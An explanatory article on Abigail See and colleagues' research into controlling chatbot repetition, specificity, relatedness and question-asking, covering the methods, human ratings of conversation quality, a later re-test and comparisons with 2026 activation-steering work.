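# Abigail See's research on controllable dialogue and human judgements of conversation quality

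## Chatbots in 2018 and how the study had people judge them

A chitchat chatbot makes social conversation rather than doing tasks such as booking tables or answering customer queries. By 2018 researchers could build chatbots that wrote fluent sentences, but talking to one for a few minutes was usually disappointing, and nobody had worked out in much detail which of their behaviours put people off. See, Roller and colleagues (2019) set out to measure this in *What makes a good conversation?*. They varied four measurable attributes of a chatbot's replies: how much it repeated itself, how rare its words were (specificity), how close its reply was in meaning to the partner's last message (response-relatedness), and how often it asked questions. Then they had people talk to the different versions and rate the conversations.

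See, the lead author, was a Stanford PhD student under Christopher Manning and did most of this work at Facebook AI Research, where her three co-authors were based. She has been a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London since January 2022. In a blog post about the study, See listed three research questions: how effectively one can control the attributes, how the attributes affect different aspects of conversational quality, and whether control can make a better chatbot overall.

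### How a chatbot of 2018 wrote a reply

The usual design was a sequence-to-sequence network, which dialogue researchers had borrowed from machine translation. An encoder turns the whole dialogue so far into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word. A decoder then writes the reply one word at a time. At each step, it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the dialogue and the reply so far. A mechanism called attention weights the encoder's vectors at each step so that the more relevant parts of the dialogue count for more. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the replies that people actually wrote.

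The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its logarithm is a sum. For a reply y to an input x:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Ideally, the chatbot would return the reply with the highest total. But the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, so chatbots have to use an approximate search, as Kulikov, Miller and colleagues explain in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018). Greedy search picks the most likely word at each step and never revises its choice. Beam search keeps several partial sentences at once.

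See's doctoral thesis, *Neural Generation of Open-Ended Text and Dialogue* (2021), gives the example of translating the French "il m'a entarté" with a search that keeps two partial sentences at each step. The two likeliest first words are "he" and "I". The search extends each with its two likeliest next words, keeps the best two of the four candidates, and repeats, setting a sentence aside once it reaches an end marker. Every extra word lowers a sentence's total score, which unfairly favours short sentences: "he hit me with pie" scores −4.1, while the more natural "he hit me with a pie" scores −4.5. Dividing each total by the sentence's length, including the end marker, changes the scores to −0.68 and −0.64, so the more natural sentence ranks higher.

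Chatbots of this kind had recognisable failings, which See and colleagues illustrate with examples from their own chatbot. It was dull, often asking "What music do you like?" and saying of its own tastes, "I like all kinds of music." It also ignored what its partner said. If someone said their grandfather died last month, a decent reply would be to say sorry and ask whether the two were close, but the chatbot frequently asked things like "Do you have any pets?"

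The chatbot's main fault was repetition. See and colleagues distinguish repetition within a single reply, repetition of the partner's words, and repetition of the chatbot's own earlier replies, which was by far the worst of the three. With beam search, 46.85% of the chatbot's two-word sequences repeated ones from its earlier turns, compared with 4.65% for speakers in the human-written conversations.

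The study generated replies with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. See later wrote in her blog post that this goal had since emerged as a key cause of repetitive and generic output, and that beam search was perhaps not the best choice for chitchat. Methods that pick the next word at random from the likely ones may do better. The study's controls were therefore partly correcting faults that a different generation method would have made milder, and the study did not test whether the controls work as well with random sampling.

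### The PersonaChat task and the baseline

A chatbot also needs something to talk about. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) thought that some of the problems with chitchat models came from a shortage of good public data, so they built a dataset called PersonaChat. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write 1,155 personas, each a character sketch of at least five short sentences. They then paired workers at random, gave each a persona to play, and told them to chat naturally and get to know each other. In one conversation, a skier who hates Mexican food meets an artist with four children who is about to watch *Game of Thrones*. When the skier mentions having no children, the artist replies that this just means keeping all the popcorn, and the skier, whose persona likes Cheetos, adds Cheetos to the list.

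In an early trial the workers talked about themselves too much, so Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to both ask and answer questions. PersonaChat is a getting-to-know-you game between strangers, so the number of questions a chatbot should ask there may not suit a chat between friends.

See and colleagues' baseline, the plain chatbot to which they later added controls, was a sequence-to-sequence network with two layers of LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text in order and carries a running memory forward. They trained it first on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and responses, then on 8,939 PersonaChat conversations. At each turn, its input was its own persona followed by the dialogue so far, with markers to show who had spoken. It wrote its replies by beam search, keeping 20 partial sentences at a time.

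### Why a program could not do the judging

A quick way to test a chatbot is to take a real conversation, have the chatbot supply the next reply, and use a program to compare that reply with what the person actually wrote. BLEU, a standard score in machine translation, counts the word sequences they share. This is tolerable for translation, where correct answers resemble one another, but good replies in a conversation can differ much more. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a friend suggests going to see a movie. The person in the data declines and wants to do something active. A model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is also sensible but gets a BLEU score of 0.

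Liu and colleagues compared a range of such scores with human ratings of the same replies. On Twitter conversations, the best score, a version of BLEU that uses sequences of up to two words, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. On technical conversations about Ubuntu, a computer operating system, no score had a correlation that was statistically distinguishable from zero. When Liu and colleagues split the human judges at random into two groups, the correlation between the groups was about 0.95, so the automatic scores were missing most of a quality that people judged consistently.

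ConvAI2, a chatbot contest held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, used several automatic scores. One was F1, which rewards a reply for sharing words with the human reply. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) report in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* that a program that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6, while the best entrant scored 19.5.

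Having people judge single replies would solve the gibberish problem but miss other faults. Kulikov and colleagues criticize single-reply tests because the earlier turns all come from a human transcript, so the chatbot never has to follow on from its own previous replies. A chatbot that keeps saying it likes all kinds of music may pass such a test each time, because only someone who sees several turns will notice the repetition. Contradictions and a poor balance between asking and answering questions are also easy to miss in a single reply. Dinan and colleagues describe a contest entry that asked a person "what do you do for a living?" after the person had already mentioned working on computers. The person replied, "I just told you silly". Multi-turn evaluation addresses these problems by having people judge a whole conversation.

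### The ConvAI2 contest

ConvAI2 used the PersonaChat task, and two of See's co-authors, Kiela and Weston, also worked on the dataset and the contest. Twenty-three teams entered. The organisers first ranked the systems on F1, on perplexity (how improbable the real human replies are under the model, so lower is better) and on picking the real reply from 20 candidates. See and colleagues' baseline, which responded to news of a death with a question about pets, had a perplexity of 26.83 and an F1 of 17.02. They estimated that it would have come fourth out of 26 models on these automatic measures.

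The top seven teams qualified for a round judged by people, and six took part. Mechanical Turk workers chatted with a system for four to six turns and then answered one question about quality, "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?", on a scale from 1 to 4. They also had to pick which of two personas was the system's. Each system received 100 evaluations. The organisers had also tried volunteers on Facebook Messenger and Telegram, but discarded those results because so many of the chats were senseless or offensive, including one in which the volunteer typed little except "Bye" and rated the chatbot 5 out of 5.

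The team Hugging Face had the best result on every automatic measure but came second with the human judges, behind a team called Lost in Conversation. The enjoyment scores didn't explain why, so the organisers reread a sample of the conversations without knowing which system was which. They noticed a recurring complaint that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions. Across 100 conversations, it had opened a reply with a question word 107 times, compared with 12 times for humans. Dinan and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, which is reasonable because the two systems differed in many other ways. A proper test would change only how often a single chatbot asks questions and measure the effect on its ratings, which is more or less what See and colleagues did.

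### Six turns and eight questions

See and colleagues kept the contest's format and its enjoyment question, and added seven other questions. They tested 28 configurations of their model. Two had no controls, one using greedy search and the other beam search. Five varied repetition, six varied question-asking, ten varied specificity and five varied response-relatedness. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each configuration. Some crowdworkers chatted with another person instead of a chatbot, to show what score a human would get.

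Each conversation lasted six turns, after which the crowdworker answered these questions in this order:

| Measure | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | How much did you enjoy talking to this user? | From 1 (not at all) to 4 (a lot) |
| Interestingness | How interesting or boring did you find this conversation? | From 1 (very boring) to 4 (very interesting) |
| Inquisitiveness | How much did the user try to get to know you? | From 1 (didn't ask about me at all) to 4 (asked about me too much); 3 is best |
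| Listening | How much did the user seem to pay attention to what you said? | From 1 (always ignored me) to 4 (always paid attention) |
| Avoiding repetition | How repetitive was this user? | From 1 (repeated themselves over and over) to 3 (always said something new) |
| Fluency | How naturally did this user speak English? | From 1 (very unnaturally) to 4 (very naturally) |
| Making sense | How often did this user say something which did NOT make sense? | From 1 (never made any sense) to 4 (everything made complete sense) |
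| Humanness | Do you think this user is a bot or a human? | From 1 (definitely a bot) to 4 (definitely a human) |

As in the contest, a last item asked for the partner's persona out of two.

Engagingness and humanness are the two overall judgements of quality. See and colleagues expected their controls to directly affect four of the other qualities: avoiding repetition, interestingness, listening and inquisitiveness. They included fluency and making sense to check whether a control that made the chatbot livelier also made it less fluent or coherent.

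Two of the scales differ from the others. Avoiding repetition stops at 3, because See and colleagues found that three options made for clearer instructions. Inquisitiveness goes up to 4, but its best score is 3, since a 1 or a 2 means too few questions and a 4 means too many. This makes its average hard to interpret, because a chatbot averages 3 if all its partners answer 3, but also if half answer 2 and half answer 4.

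The study also departed from ConvAI2 in three small ways. See and colleagues corrected the chatbot's capitals and spacing before showing its replies, because the contest's raw lowercase text made fluency harder to judge. They fixed the conversation length at six turns so that repetition had time to appear. They used personas that were already public, so they were free to publish every conversation.

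Raters differ in temperament. Some hand out 4s freely and others almost never do, so a chatbot that happens to draw harsh raters will look worse than it is. See and colleagues corrected for this with a method from Kulikov and colleagues, who treat each rating as a sum:

rating = quality of the chatbot + bias of the rater + random noise

A statistical procedure uses all the ratings to estimate each chatbot's quality and each rater's bias together. If one rater scores chatbots about a point lower than other people score the same chatbots, the procedure attributes much of the gap to the rater, so a 2 from this person counts for more than a 2 from someone generous. The procedure initially assumes that each rater is probably close to neutral and adjusts this only as evidence accumulates, so it can do little to correct for the bias of someone who has rated a single conversation. The result is a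 calibrated score for each chatbot, with a margin of uncertainty.

Calibration removes differences between raters, but not a bias they all share. There is some reason to suspect such a bias, because Dinan and colleagues found that paid workers in ConvAI2 tended to rate the chatbots higher than unpaid volunteers did.

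## Two ways to control a chatbot's replies

See and colleagues wanted a control method that worked for several attributes and that they could adjust without training a new chatbot for each setting. They compared two methods. Conditional training (CT) trains the network with an extra input that states the desired level of an attribute. Weighted decoding (WD) leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts the scores of candidate words while the chatbot writes its reply. Earlier researchers had used CT to control the length of generated text, and WD in an interactive poetry generator. As far as See and colleagues knew, nobody had systematically compared two such general methods across several attributes.

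### Conditional training

CT adds a control variable z to the network's input, so the network learns P(y | x, z) instead of P(y | x). For specificity, the procedure goes like this:

1. A program measures how rare the words are in every reply in the training data.
2. The program sorts the replies into ten buckets of equal size, from the most generic to the most specific. A reply's bucket number is its z.
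3. The network learns a separate vector of ten numbers for each bucket. The decoder receives the current bucket's vector at every step, alongside its usual input.
4. After training, the experimenter chooses a bucket, and the chatbot writes replies that resemble the ones in it.

For a reply of T words, training minimises this loss:

loss = −(1/T) × [log P(y₁ | x, z) + log P(y₂ | x, z, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, z, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

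This is the baseline's training loss with z added. Nothing in it directly rewards replies that match z, so the network learns to use z only as far as it helps predict the reply. The label for the most specific bucket helps a lot, because rare words are more likely in those replies. If a label helps less, or the network doesn't learn how to use it, the control will be weak.

See and colleagues continued training the finished baseline chatbot on PersonaChat with the new input. Giving the decoder two vectors allows control of two attributes at once.

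Most earlier work had set the control separately for each sentence. See and colleagues used one setting for a whole conversation, which matters most for questions. If each reply were set to "question" or "no question", someone would have to build a separate program to decide when a question was due. Their setting, z, ran from 0 to 10, and a setting of 7 meant that about 70% of replies should contain a question mark. To train the network, they filled bucket 7 with a random mixture of 70% questions and 30% other replies, and filled the other buckets in matching proportions. The label therefore sets only how likely a question is, and the network has to determine from the dialogue whether a particular reply should be one. They found that it was generally good at this.

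### Weighted decoding

WD adds a term to the score of each candidate word w:

score(w) = score of the reply so far + log P(w | x, reply so far) + weight × feature(w)

The feature is a number that a program can compute for any word, such as its rarity, or a 1 or 0 for whether it would cause a repetition. The experimenter chooses the weight. A positive weight favours words with a high feature value, and a negative one discourages them. Several controls can run together, each with its own term.

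In her blog post, See gives the example of a chatbot that would normally write "I like watching movies" but switches to "I like watching sunrises" when the control favours rare words. Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose the network gives "movies" a probability of 0.20 and "sunrises" 0.05, and their rarities are 0.3 and 0.7. Leaving out the score of the reply so far, which is the same for both, and using natural logarithms:

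- movies: −1.61 + 0.3 × weight
- sunrises: −3.00 + 0.7 × weight

With no control, "movies" leads "sunrises" by 1.39. Each unit of weight narrows the gap by 0.4, so "sunrises" moves ahead once the weight exceeds about 3.5. At a weight of 4, "movies" scores −0.41 and "sunrises" scores −0.20.

The bonus doesn't depend on whether a word fits the sentence. Only the probability does, and it has less influence as the weight grows. At a weight of 10, a word with a rarity of 1 gains a factor of about 22,000 over a word with a rarity of 0, which is enough to outweigh most differences in probability.

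### Repetition

See and colleagues defined five yes-or-no features to control repetition. Three flag a word that would complete a two-word sequence already in the chatbot's earlier replies, in the current reply, or in the partner's messages. The other two flag content words (words other than "the", "of" and the like) that the chatbot has already used in an earlier reply or in the current one. A negative weight on a feature penalises the repetition, and a weight of minus infinity bans it.

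A weight of −0.5 cut the share of the chatbot's word pairs that had appeared in its earlier turns from 46.85% to 19.70%. A weight of −1.25 cut the share to 4.62%, about the same as for human speakers, and −3.5 cut it to 0.75%.

The repetition-controlled baseline used the −3.5 penalty and also banned the chatbot from reusing any content word. The study added its other controls to this baseline. On the study's measure of content words reused from earlier turns, human speakers score 9.62% and this chatbot scores zero. Once the chatbot has mentioned its piano, it cannot use the word again, even when its partner asks about the piano. That is probably tolerable over six turns but would be a serious handicap in a long conversation.

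Conditional training (CT) failed to control repetition. See and colleagues labelled each training reply by how much it overlapped with the same speaker's earlier replies, but the people in PersonaChat seldom repeated themselves badly, so the network had too few examples to learn what the label meant. Adding artificial examples might have helped, but the researchers left that for future work.

### Specificity

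The measure of specificity starts from how many replies in the dataset contain a word. If there are R replies and c of them contain the word w, its inverse document frequency is:

IDF(w) = log(R / c)

Normalised inverse document frequency (NIDF) rescales this so that the commonest word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1:

NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − lowest IDF) / (highest IDF − lowest IDF)

Suppose there are 10,000 replies, where the most common word appears in 5,000 of them and the rarest in one. A word that appears in 100 replies then has an NIDF of 0.46. NIDF measures only rarity, so a stray foreign word can score higher than an informative detail.

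WD uses each word's NIDF as its feature. See and colleagues show what different weights do to the reply when someone says they are studying law:

| Weight | Chatbot's reply | Average NIDF of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | "Oh", then a long row of full stops | 0.006 |
| 0 | "That sounds like a lot of fun!" | 0.171 |
| 3 | The same, plus "How long have you been studying?" | 0.183 |
| 7 | "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test" | 0.385 |
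| 10 | "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui bu […]" | 0.719 |

A weight of 3 clearly improves the reply, but a weight of 7 makes it nonsense. The weight at which this happens differs between messages, so a weight that works for one may be too high for another.

Conditional training (CT) also controlled specificity, but less strongly than weighted decoding (WD). For the same message, CT gave "Sounds like you are a great person!" at bucket 0 and "That sounds like a rewarding career!" at bucket 8. Across many test dialogues, the average normalized inverse document frequency (NIDF), a measure of word rareness, ranged from 0.148 to 0.246 with CT and from 0.111 to 0.404 with the WD weights that people later rated. Human replies average 0.212, which both methods can reach, so WD's wider range is of little practical use.

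However, CT also made the chatbot ask fewer questions. At bucket 7, where its replies were about as specific as human ones, 16.51% of them contained a question, compared with 49.98% for the repetition-controlled baseline. WD produced similarly specific replies at a weight of 4, and 45.53% of them contained a question. Questions tend to use common words, so specific replies in the training data are presumably less often questions, and CT reproduces this pattern as well as the rarer words. A person who rates the CT version is therefore reacting to both the change in specificity and the drop in questions.

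### Response-relatedness

The study measured how close a reply is to the partner's last message using GloVe, a ready-made set of word vectors that are similar for words with similar uses. It computed a vector for the whole message by taking a weighted average of the message's word vectors and subtracting a component that most sentences share. The WD feature for a candidate word is the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the message's vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated.

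When someone asked "Do you go get coffee often", the uncontrolled chatbot said it did when it was not playing the piano. At a weight of 5 it replied, "I do, usually at starbucks." At 11 the reply broke down into a list: "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." Each item earns a bonus for being related to coffee, and the bonus does not favour sentences over lists. Repeating the partner's words is the easiest way to score well, so See and colleagues also had to ban the chatbot from copying the partner's word pairs.

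WD raised the measured similarity, but it is doubtful that this measure captures what the researchers wanted. Human replies have an average similarity of 0.169 to the previous message, and the repetition-controlled baseline was already at 0.168. A weight of 5 raised this to 0.436, far above the human average. A good reply often moves the conversation on and need not use words similar to those in the previous message. Word vectors can also link unrelated things. In one conversation that See describes, the chatbot connected "mickey d's", slang for McDonald's, with Mickey Mouse.

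CT hardly worked for this attribute, as the network learned only a very weak connection between the label and how related its replies were. See and colleagues found more generally that a network trained with CT could learn simple properties of a reply, such as whether it contained a question mark or how generic it was overall, but not how the reply related to the message before it.

### Question-asking

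WD can encourage questions only through individual words, so See and colleagues tried a feature that flags "how", "what", "who" and similar words, along with the question mark. A negative weight discourages even statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", while a positive weight can produce "What???????" or "Who? When? How?"

Conditional training (CT) could use whether the whole reply contained a question mark, which is much closer to measuring question-asking itself. Raising the setting from 0 to 10 increased the share of replies with a question from 1.40% to 97.72%, without the gibberish. The researchers tested only this version of question control with human raters.

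The two methods then conflicted. With the repetition penalties on, the top setting produced questions only 79.67% of the time, because so many questions contain the same word pairs, such as "do you" and "what is". Once the chatbot has asked one question with "do you", the −3.5 penalty cuts the chance of completing that pair again to about 3% of what it was, so beam search tends to drop the question before finishing it.

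The solution was to apply the word-pair penalty later. The chatbot first ran beam search without the penalty, then used it to rerank the finished candidates. Reranking could still favor the less repetitive of two questions, but the penalty no longer removed questions early in the search. This raised the rate to 99.54%, but the share of word pairs that repeated earlier turns also rose, from 1.27% to 7.64%.

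The penalties also affected the middle settings. Setting 4 produced questions in 48.88% of replies, against a target of 40%, and setting 7 in 65.65%, against a target of 70%. The measured rates are therefore more useful than the setting numbers for interpreting the human ratings.

### Choosing between the methods

Conditional training (CT) usually produces fluent replies, because the network has learned from real examples what a specific reply or a question looks like. However, it may not learn to follow the control setting. Weighted decoding (WD) can force almost any feature into the reply if the weight is high enough, but the result may be nonsense.

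CT requires retraining and enough examples of the attribute. WD needs neither, but it makes the chatbot slower to reply. CT can control properties of a whole sentence, though their values must be sorted into buckets, while WD can use a continuous scale but only for properties of single words.

In her thesis, See calls CT "more stable and principled" and notes that it became the more widely used of the two methods. Her judgement is fair for the replies CT produces, but in this study CT failed to control two of the four attributes, including repetition, the chatbot's worst fault.

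All these results also depend on beam search, which See later had doubts about. In the study, the same trained network without any controls asked questions in 6.46% of its replies with greedy search and 80.87% with beam search, compared with 28.80% for human speakers.

WD can also run with random sampling, but the study did not test this. In the invented example, greedy search would switch abruptly from "movies" to "sunrises" at a weight of 3.5, whereas sampling would make "sunrises" gradually more frequent as the weight increased. The field had not settled on sampling by 2021. See notes in her thesis that two large chatbots, Meena and DialoGPT, sampled several replies and kept the best-ranked one, while BlenderBot still used beam search with repetition blocking.

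### Similar methods in 2026

A user can ask a present-day language model for the level they want. As in CT, the desired level is part of the input, and this approach can fail in a similar way. *GenCtrl* (2026) tested whether models could write a story at a requested level of formality. A separate program scored each story, and the model then received feedback giving the requested and actual levels. Over five rounds, one small model, SmolLM3-3B, proved uncontrollable, and the tests also showed strong overshooting despite the feedback. Larger models did better.

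Activation steering is closer to WD. It leaves the trained model alone and adds a vector to the model's internal state as it writes. Typically, researchers find the vector by subtracting the average state for ordinary text from the average state for text that shows the desired trait. They then multiply it by a chosen strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which the effect on each candidate word is:

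new score(w) = old score(w) + strength × (how well w matches the vector)

This has the same form as WD, except that the bonus comes from the model's internal states rather than a hand-written feature. Real models are more complicated, and the similarity does not show that one method grew out of the other, but the trade-off is much the same. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that any small amount of steering makes the simplified model worse at predicting ordinary text, roughly in proportion to the square of the steering strength, and they saw the same pattern in real language models. They also proved that at very high strengths a real model's output stops depending on the prompt. When they steered strongly towards joy, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", much like the list of coffee drinks. Their analysis suggests a useful middle range of strengths,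 where the trait is present and the text is still coherent.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used steering to control the kind of question a model asks, not how often it asks one. The prompt told Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, to ask one question about a topic, and steering pushed it towards one of seven kinds, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. Another language model judged the results on 200 test items. Stronger steering produced more questions of the intended kind, and for four of the seven kinds the best success rate exceeded 90%, but high strengths made the questions less fluent or less like questions. Morise describes this as a trade-off that the strength setting controls. The safe range again varied, as questions about causes and evidence began to deteriorate at lower strengths than the others.

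## What the ratings showed, and a re-test of the same conversations

The controls made the chatbot much more enjoyable to talk to. With plain beam search, its calibrated engagingness was 2.29 out of 4. The repetition-controlled baseline scored 2.82, the best version with added specificity 2.96 and the best version with added questions 2.99, while human partners scored 3.04. See and colleagues give these calibrated averages for the main versions:

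| Measure | Beam search | Repetition-controlled baseline | More specific (WD, weight 4) | More questions (CT, setting 7) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 2.29 | 2.82 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 3.04 |
| Interestingness | 2.29 | 2.84 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Inquisitiveness (3 is best) | 2.42 | 2.62 | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.44 |
| Listening | 2.47 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3.32 |
| Avoiding repetition (out of 3) | 2.08 | 2.86 | 2.84 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
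| Fluency | 3.09 | 3.53 | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.36 |
| Making sense | 3.35 | 3.58 | 3.54 | 3.47 | 3.68 |
| Humanness | 1.71 | 2.40 | 2.44 | 2.35 | 3.35 |

Each average has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the errors in two averages are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a gap smaller than about 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

### Most of the gain came from less repetition

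Engagingness rose by 0.70 from beam search to the best controlled chatbot, and repetition control accounted for 0.53 of that. This part of the result is solid, because the gain is more than three times its standard deviation and the scores on all the other measures rose too.

The repetition penalties also cut the share of replies containing a question from 80.87% to 49.98%, but this drop is unlikely to be the main reason for the ratings. Another version kept the penalties but asked questions in 79.67% of its replies, and it still scored 2.87.

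The further gains from specificity (0.14) and questions (0.17) are much less certain, because each is only about one standard deviation. They also depend on the baseline. The word-pair penalty alone, without the baseline's ban on reusing content words, scored 2.93, and the gains over that score are only 0.03 and 0.06.

Stronger repetition control alone did just as well. For the relatedness experiment, See and colleagues also banned the chatbot from repeating a word pair within a reply or copying one from its partner. With the relatedness weight at zero, this version scored 2.97. They discovered this too late to rebuild their other chatbots with the stronger control.

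None of the rated chatbots controlled both specificity and question-asking. See and colleagues expected the combination to do better, but did not have the time or budget to try it. When See writes that controlling repetition, specificity and question-asking made chatbots almost as engaging as humans, she is describing results from separate chatbots.

### How many questions to ask

The study tested six settings for question-asking:

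| Replies with a question | Engagingness | Inquisitiveness | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.84 | 2.36 | 3.10 |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 2.47 | 3.14 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 2.53 | 3.24 |
| 65.7% | 2.99 | 2.66 | 3.11 |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.63 | 2.94 |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 2.79 | 3.00 |

See and colleagues conclude that a question-asking rate of 65.7% is the most engaging, more than double the human rate of 28.8%, and that a rate of 48.9% makes the best listener. "Ask more questions" is one of the closing recommendations in See's blog post.

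The ratings don't establish 65.7% as the best rate of question-asking. The six engagingness scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, which is less than the uncertainty in any one of them, so chance alone could produce the whole spread. Raters noticed the questions, since inquisitiveness scores rose from 2.36 to 2.79, but they enjoyed a chatbot that hardly ever asked one about as much as the baseline. The peak in listening scores is also doubtful, because the repetition-controlled baseline asked questions at almost the same rate as the chatbot at that peak, 49.98%, and scored only 3.10.

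Although the 99.5% version asked questions constantly, only 11.9% of raters said that it asked about them too much. But raters identified its persona correctly 72% of the time, compared with 87% for the baseline, presumably because it revealed less about itself. See and colleagues warn that people may be less patient with constant questions in real life.

Other evidence from the same task is mixed. *Aiming to Know You Better Perhaps Makes Me a More Engaging Dialogue Partner* (2018) found that chatbots became more engaging when a program reranked their replies to favour learning about the partner, and attributed the lower scores without it to a lack of questions. The ConvAI2 organisers, however, suspected that too many questions hurt Hugging Face's entry. Dinan and colleagues add that questions make a conversation feel disjointed, especially when they are unrelated to what came before. See's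 65.7% version often commented on the partner's message and then asked a question in the same turn. The kind of question may therefore matter more than the number, but neither study tested this.

### Specificity and relatedness

Raters found both extremes of specificity less engaging. Engagingness was 2.96 at a WD weight of 4, the setting closest to human specificity, but 2.41 at a weight of −10 and 2.39 at a weight of 8.

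Ratings for fluency and making sense fell as the model used rarer words. Fluency fell from 3.53 for the baseline to 3.45 at a weight of 4, 3.34 at 6 and 2.54 at 8. The score for making sense fell from 3.58 to 3.54, 3.41 and 2.87 at the same weights. The drops at a weight of 4 are too small to be sure of on their own, but they fit the trend.

The ratings for CT showed no such pattern. See and colleagues report smaller benefits at bucket 7, which scored 2.91 for engagingness, but bucket 0, the most generic, scored 2.93. Buckets 2, 4 and 9 scored between 2.74 and 2.80. The ratings provide little evidence that specificity made much difference within CT's narrower range.

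Making replies more related to the partner's last message did not help. Engagingness fell from 2.97 with no relatedness control to 2.83 at a weight of 5, 2.42 at 10 and 2.06 at 13. This surprised See and colleagues, who had reviewed 100 examples beforehand and found the chatbot less likely to ignore the user at a weight of 5. But crowdworkers rated that version a slightly worse listener, at 3.13 against 3.21.

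They attribute this to the more related chatbot producing riskier replies. It used rarer words, and its score for making sense dropped from 3.70 to 3.41. They suspect that crowdworkers mind slight nonsense more than researchers do, and mind bland, unrelated replies less. That is plausible, but a lower positive weight might have done better. The lowest they tested with raters was 5, which already pushed similarity far above the human level.

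### A direct test of interestingness

See and colleagues had expected specific replies to seem more interesting, so they were surprised that the ratings barely changed. They ran a second test in which crowdworkers read two of the earlier conversations side by side, one from the repetition-controlled baseline and one from a more specific chatbot. The crowdworkers had to choose the more interesting speaker and disregard the person each chatbot was talking to.

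The researchers collected 500 judgements per comparison and kept roughly 300 after removing unreliable workers. The more specific chatbot won each time:

- WD at a weight of 6 won 84.1% of comparisons.
- WD at a weight of 4 won 75.5%.
- CT at bucket 7 won 56.2%.

All three results were statistically significant. But in the original ratings, the CT version had scored slightly lower than the baseline on interestingness (2.81 versus 2.84).

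See and colleagues offer two reasons why the ratings did not show the difference. Interestingness is subjective, so one person's 3 is hard to compare with another's, and a direct choice avoids this problem. The raters may also have been judging the task instead of the chatbot, and there is a limit to how interesting a conversation between two strangers reciting personas can be. The wording supports this second explanation, because the original question was about how interesting the *conversation* was and the new one was about the *speaker*.

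The test does not show that more specificity is better overall. The version with a weight of 6 won by the widest margin, but it was less fluent and made less sense than the version with a weight of 4. Someone reading a conversation may also forgive an odd reply more easily than the person who has to answer it.

### Enjoyable without seeming human

The chatbots came close to people on engagingness but scored much lower on humanness. The best chatbot score for humanness was 2.62, from the version with stronger repetition control, while human partners scored 3.35. See points out that a chatbot can be pleasant to talk to even when faulty logic, an unnatural style or poor social skills reveal that it isn't human. The one that connected McDonald's with Mickey Mouse got 3 for enjoyment and 1 for humanness. A study that used only one of these questions could therefore reach a very different conclusion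 about a chatbot's quality.

See also suspects that the human engagingness score was artificially low. Paid crowdworkers playing made-up characters seemed to her less engaging than people chatting for fun, and perhaps not good judges of an engaging conversation. She writes in her blog post that the team did not formally test the first idea, although both appear as conclusions in the conference slides. If she is right, "near-human" means close to the level of paid crowdworkers playing characters, which is a fairly low standard.

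### New judges for the same conversations

*Controllable Dialogue*, the project page on Facebook's dialogue research platform ParlAI, made the study's conversations public. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) used 100 conversations from each of three of the chatbots for a re-test with new judges. The team was not independent, because Weston and Roller had worked on the original study.

Each judge saw two whole conversations side by side and answered, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Li and colleagues chose this wording because it produced the highest agreement, 87.5%, in a small trial. They discarded the answers of anyone who did not prefer a conversation between humans to one with a weak chatbot.

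They call the three chatbots "repetition-controlled", "interesting" and "inquisitive", but don't give their settings. The interesting one is the WD version with a specificity weight of 4, because its scores match the rating differences they quote. The inquisitive one is a question-controlled version, almost certainly setting 7, since they say they chose the models with the highest ratings.

They also ran a cheaper test in which each chatbot talked to itself. The percentages below give the wins for each side:

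| Match-up | Chats with people | Chats with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting v. repetition-controlled | 66–34 | 73–27 |
| Inquisitive v. repetition-controlled | 58–42 | 67–33 |
| Interesting v. inquisitive | 59–41 | 63–37 |
| Human v. interesting | 52–48 | 63–37 |
| Human v. inquisitive | 71–29 | 72–28 |
| ConvAI2 winner v. interesting | 52–48 | 51–49 |
| ConvAI2 winner v. inquisitive | 52–48 | 66–34 |

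For the chats with people, Li and colleagues report that only three of the nine match-ups with known rating differences were significant. One was the interesting chatbot's win over the repetition-controlled one. The human win over the inquisitive chatbot had the widest margin, so it should also be significant. The 59–41 result is almost certainly not significant, because more than three match-ups had wider margins.

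The re-test therefore strengthens the case for specificity. See and colleagues had called its effect on engagingness significant, but Li and colleagues found a reliable difference between this pair in direct comparisons but not in the ratings. The new judges also chose the interesting chatbot as the more interesting speaker 71% of the time, close to the 75.5% in the earlier test.

The case for questions looks weaker. The question-asking chatbot had rated marginally higher than the specific one, but the new judges leaned towards the specific one, perhaps because being asked about yourself is more enjoyable than reading someone else being asked. The interesting chatbot did win significantly in the self-chats, but these are a poor test of question-asking, because a chatbot that asks a lot of questions has to talk to a partner that does the same.

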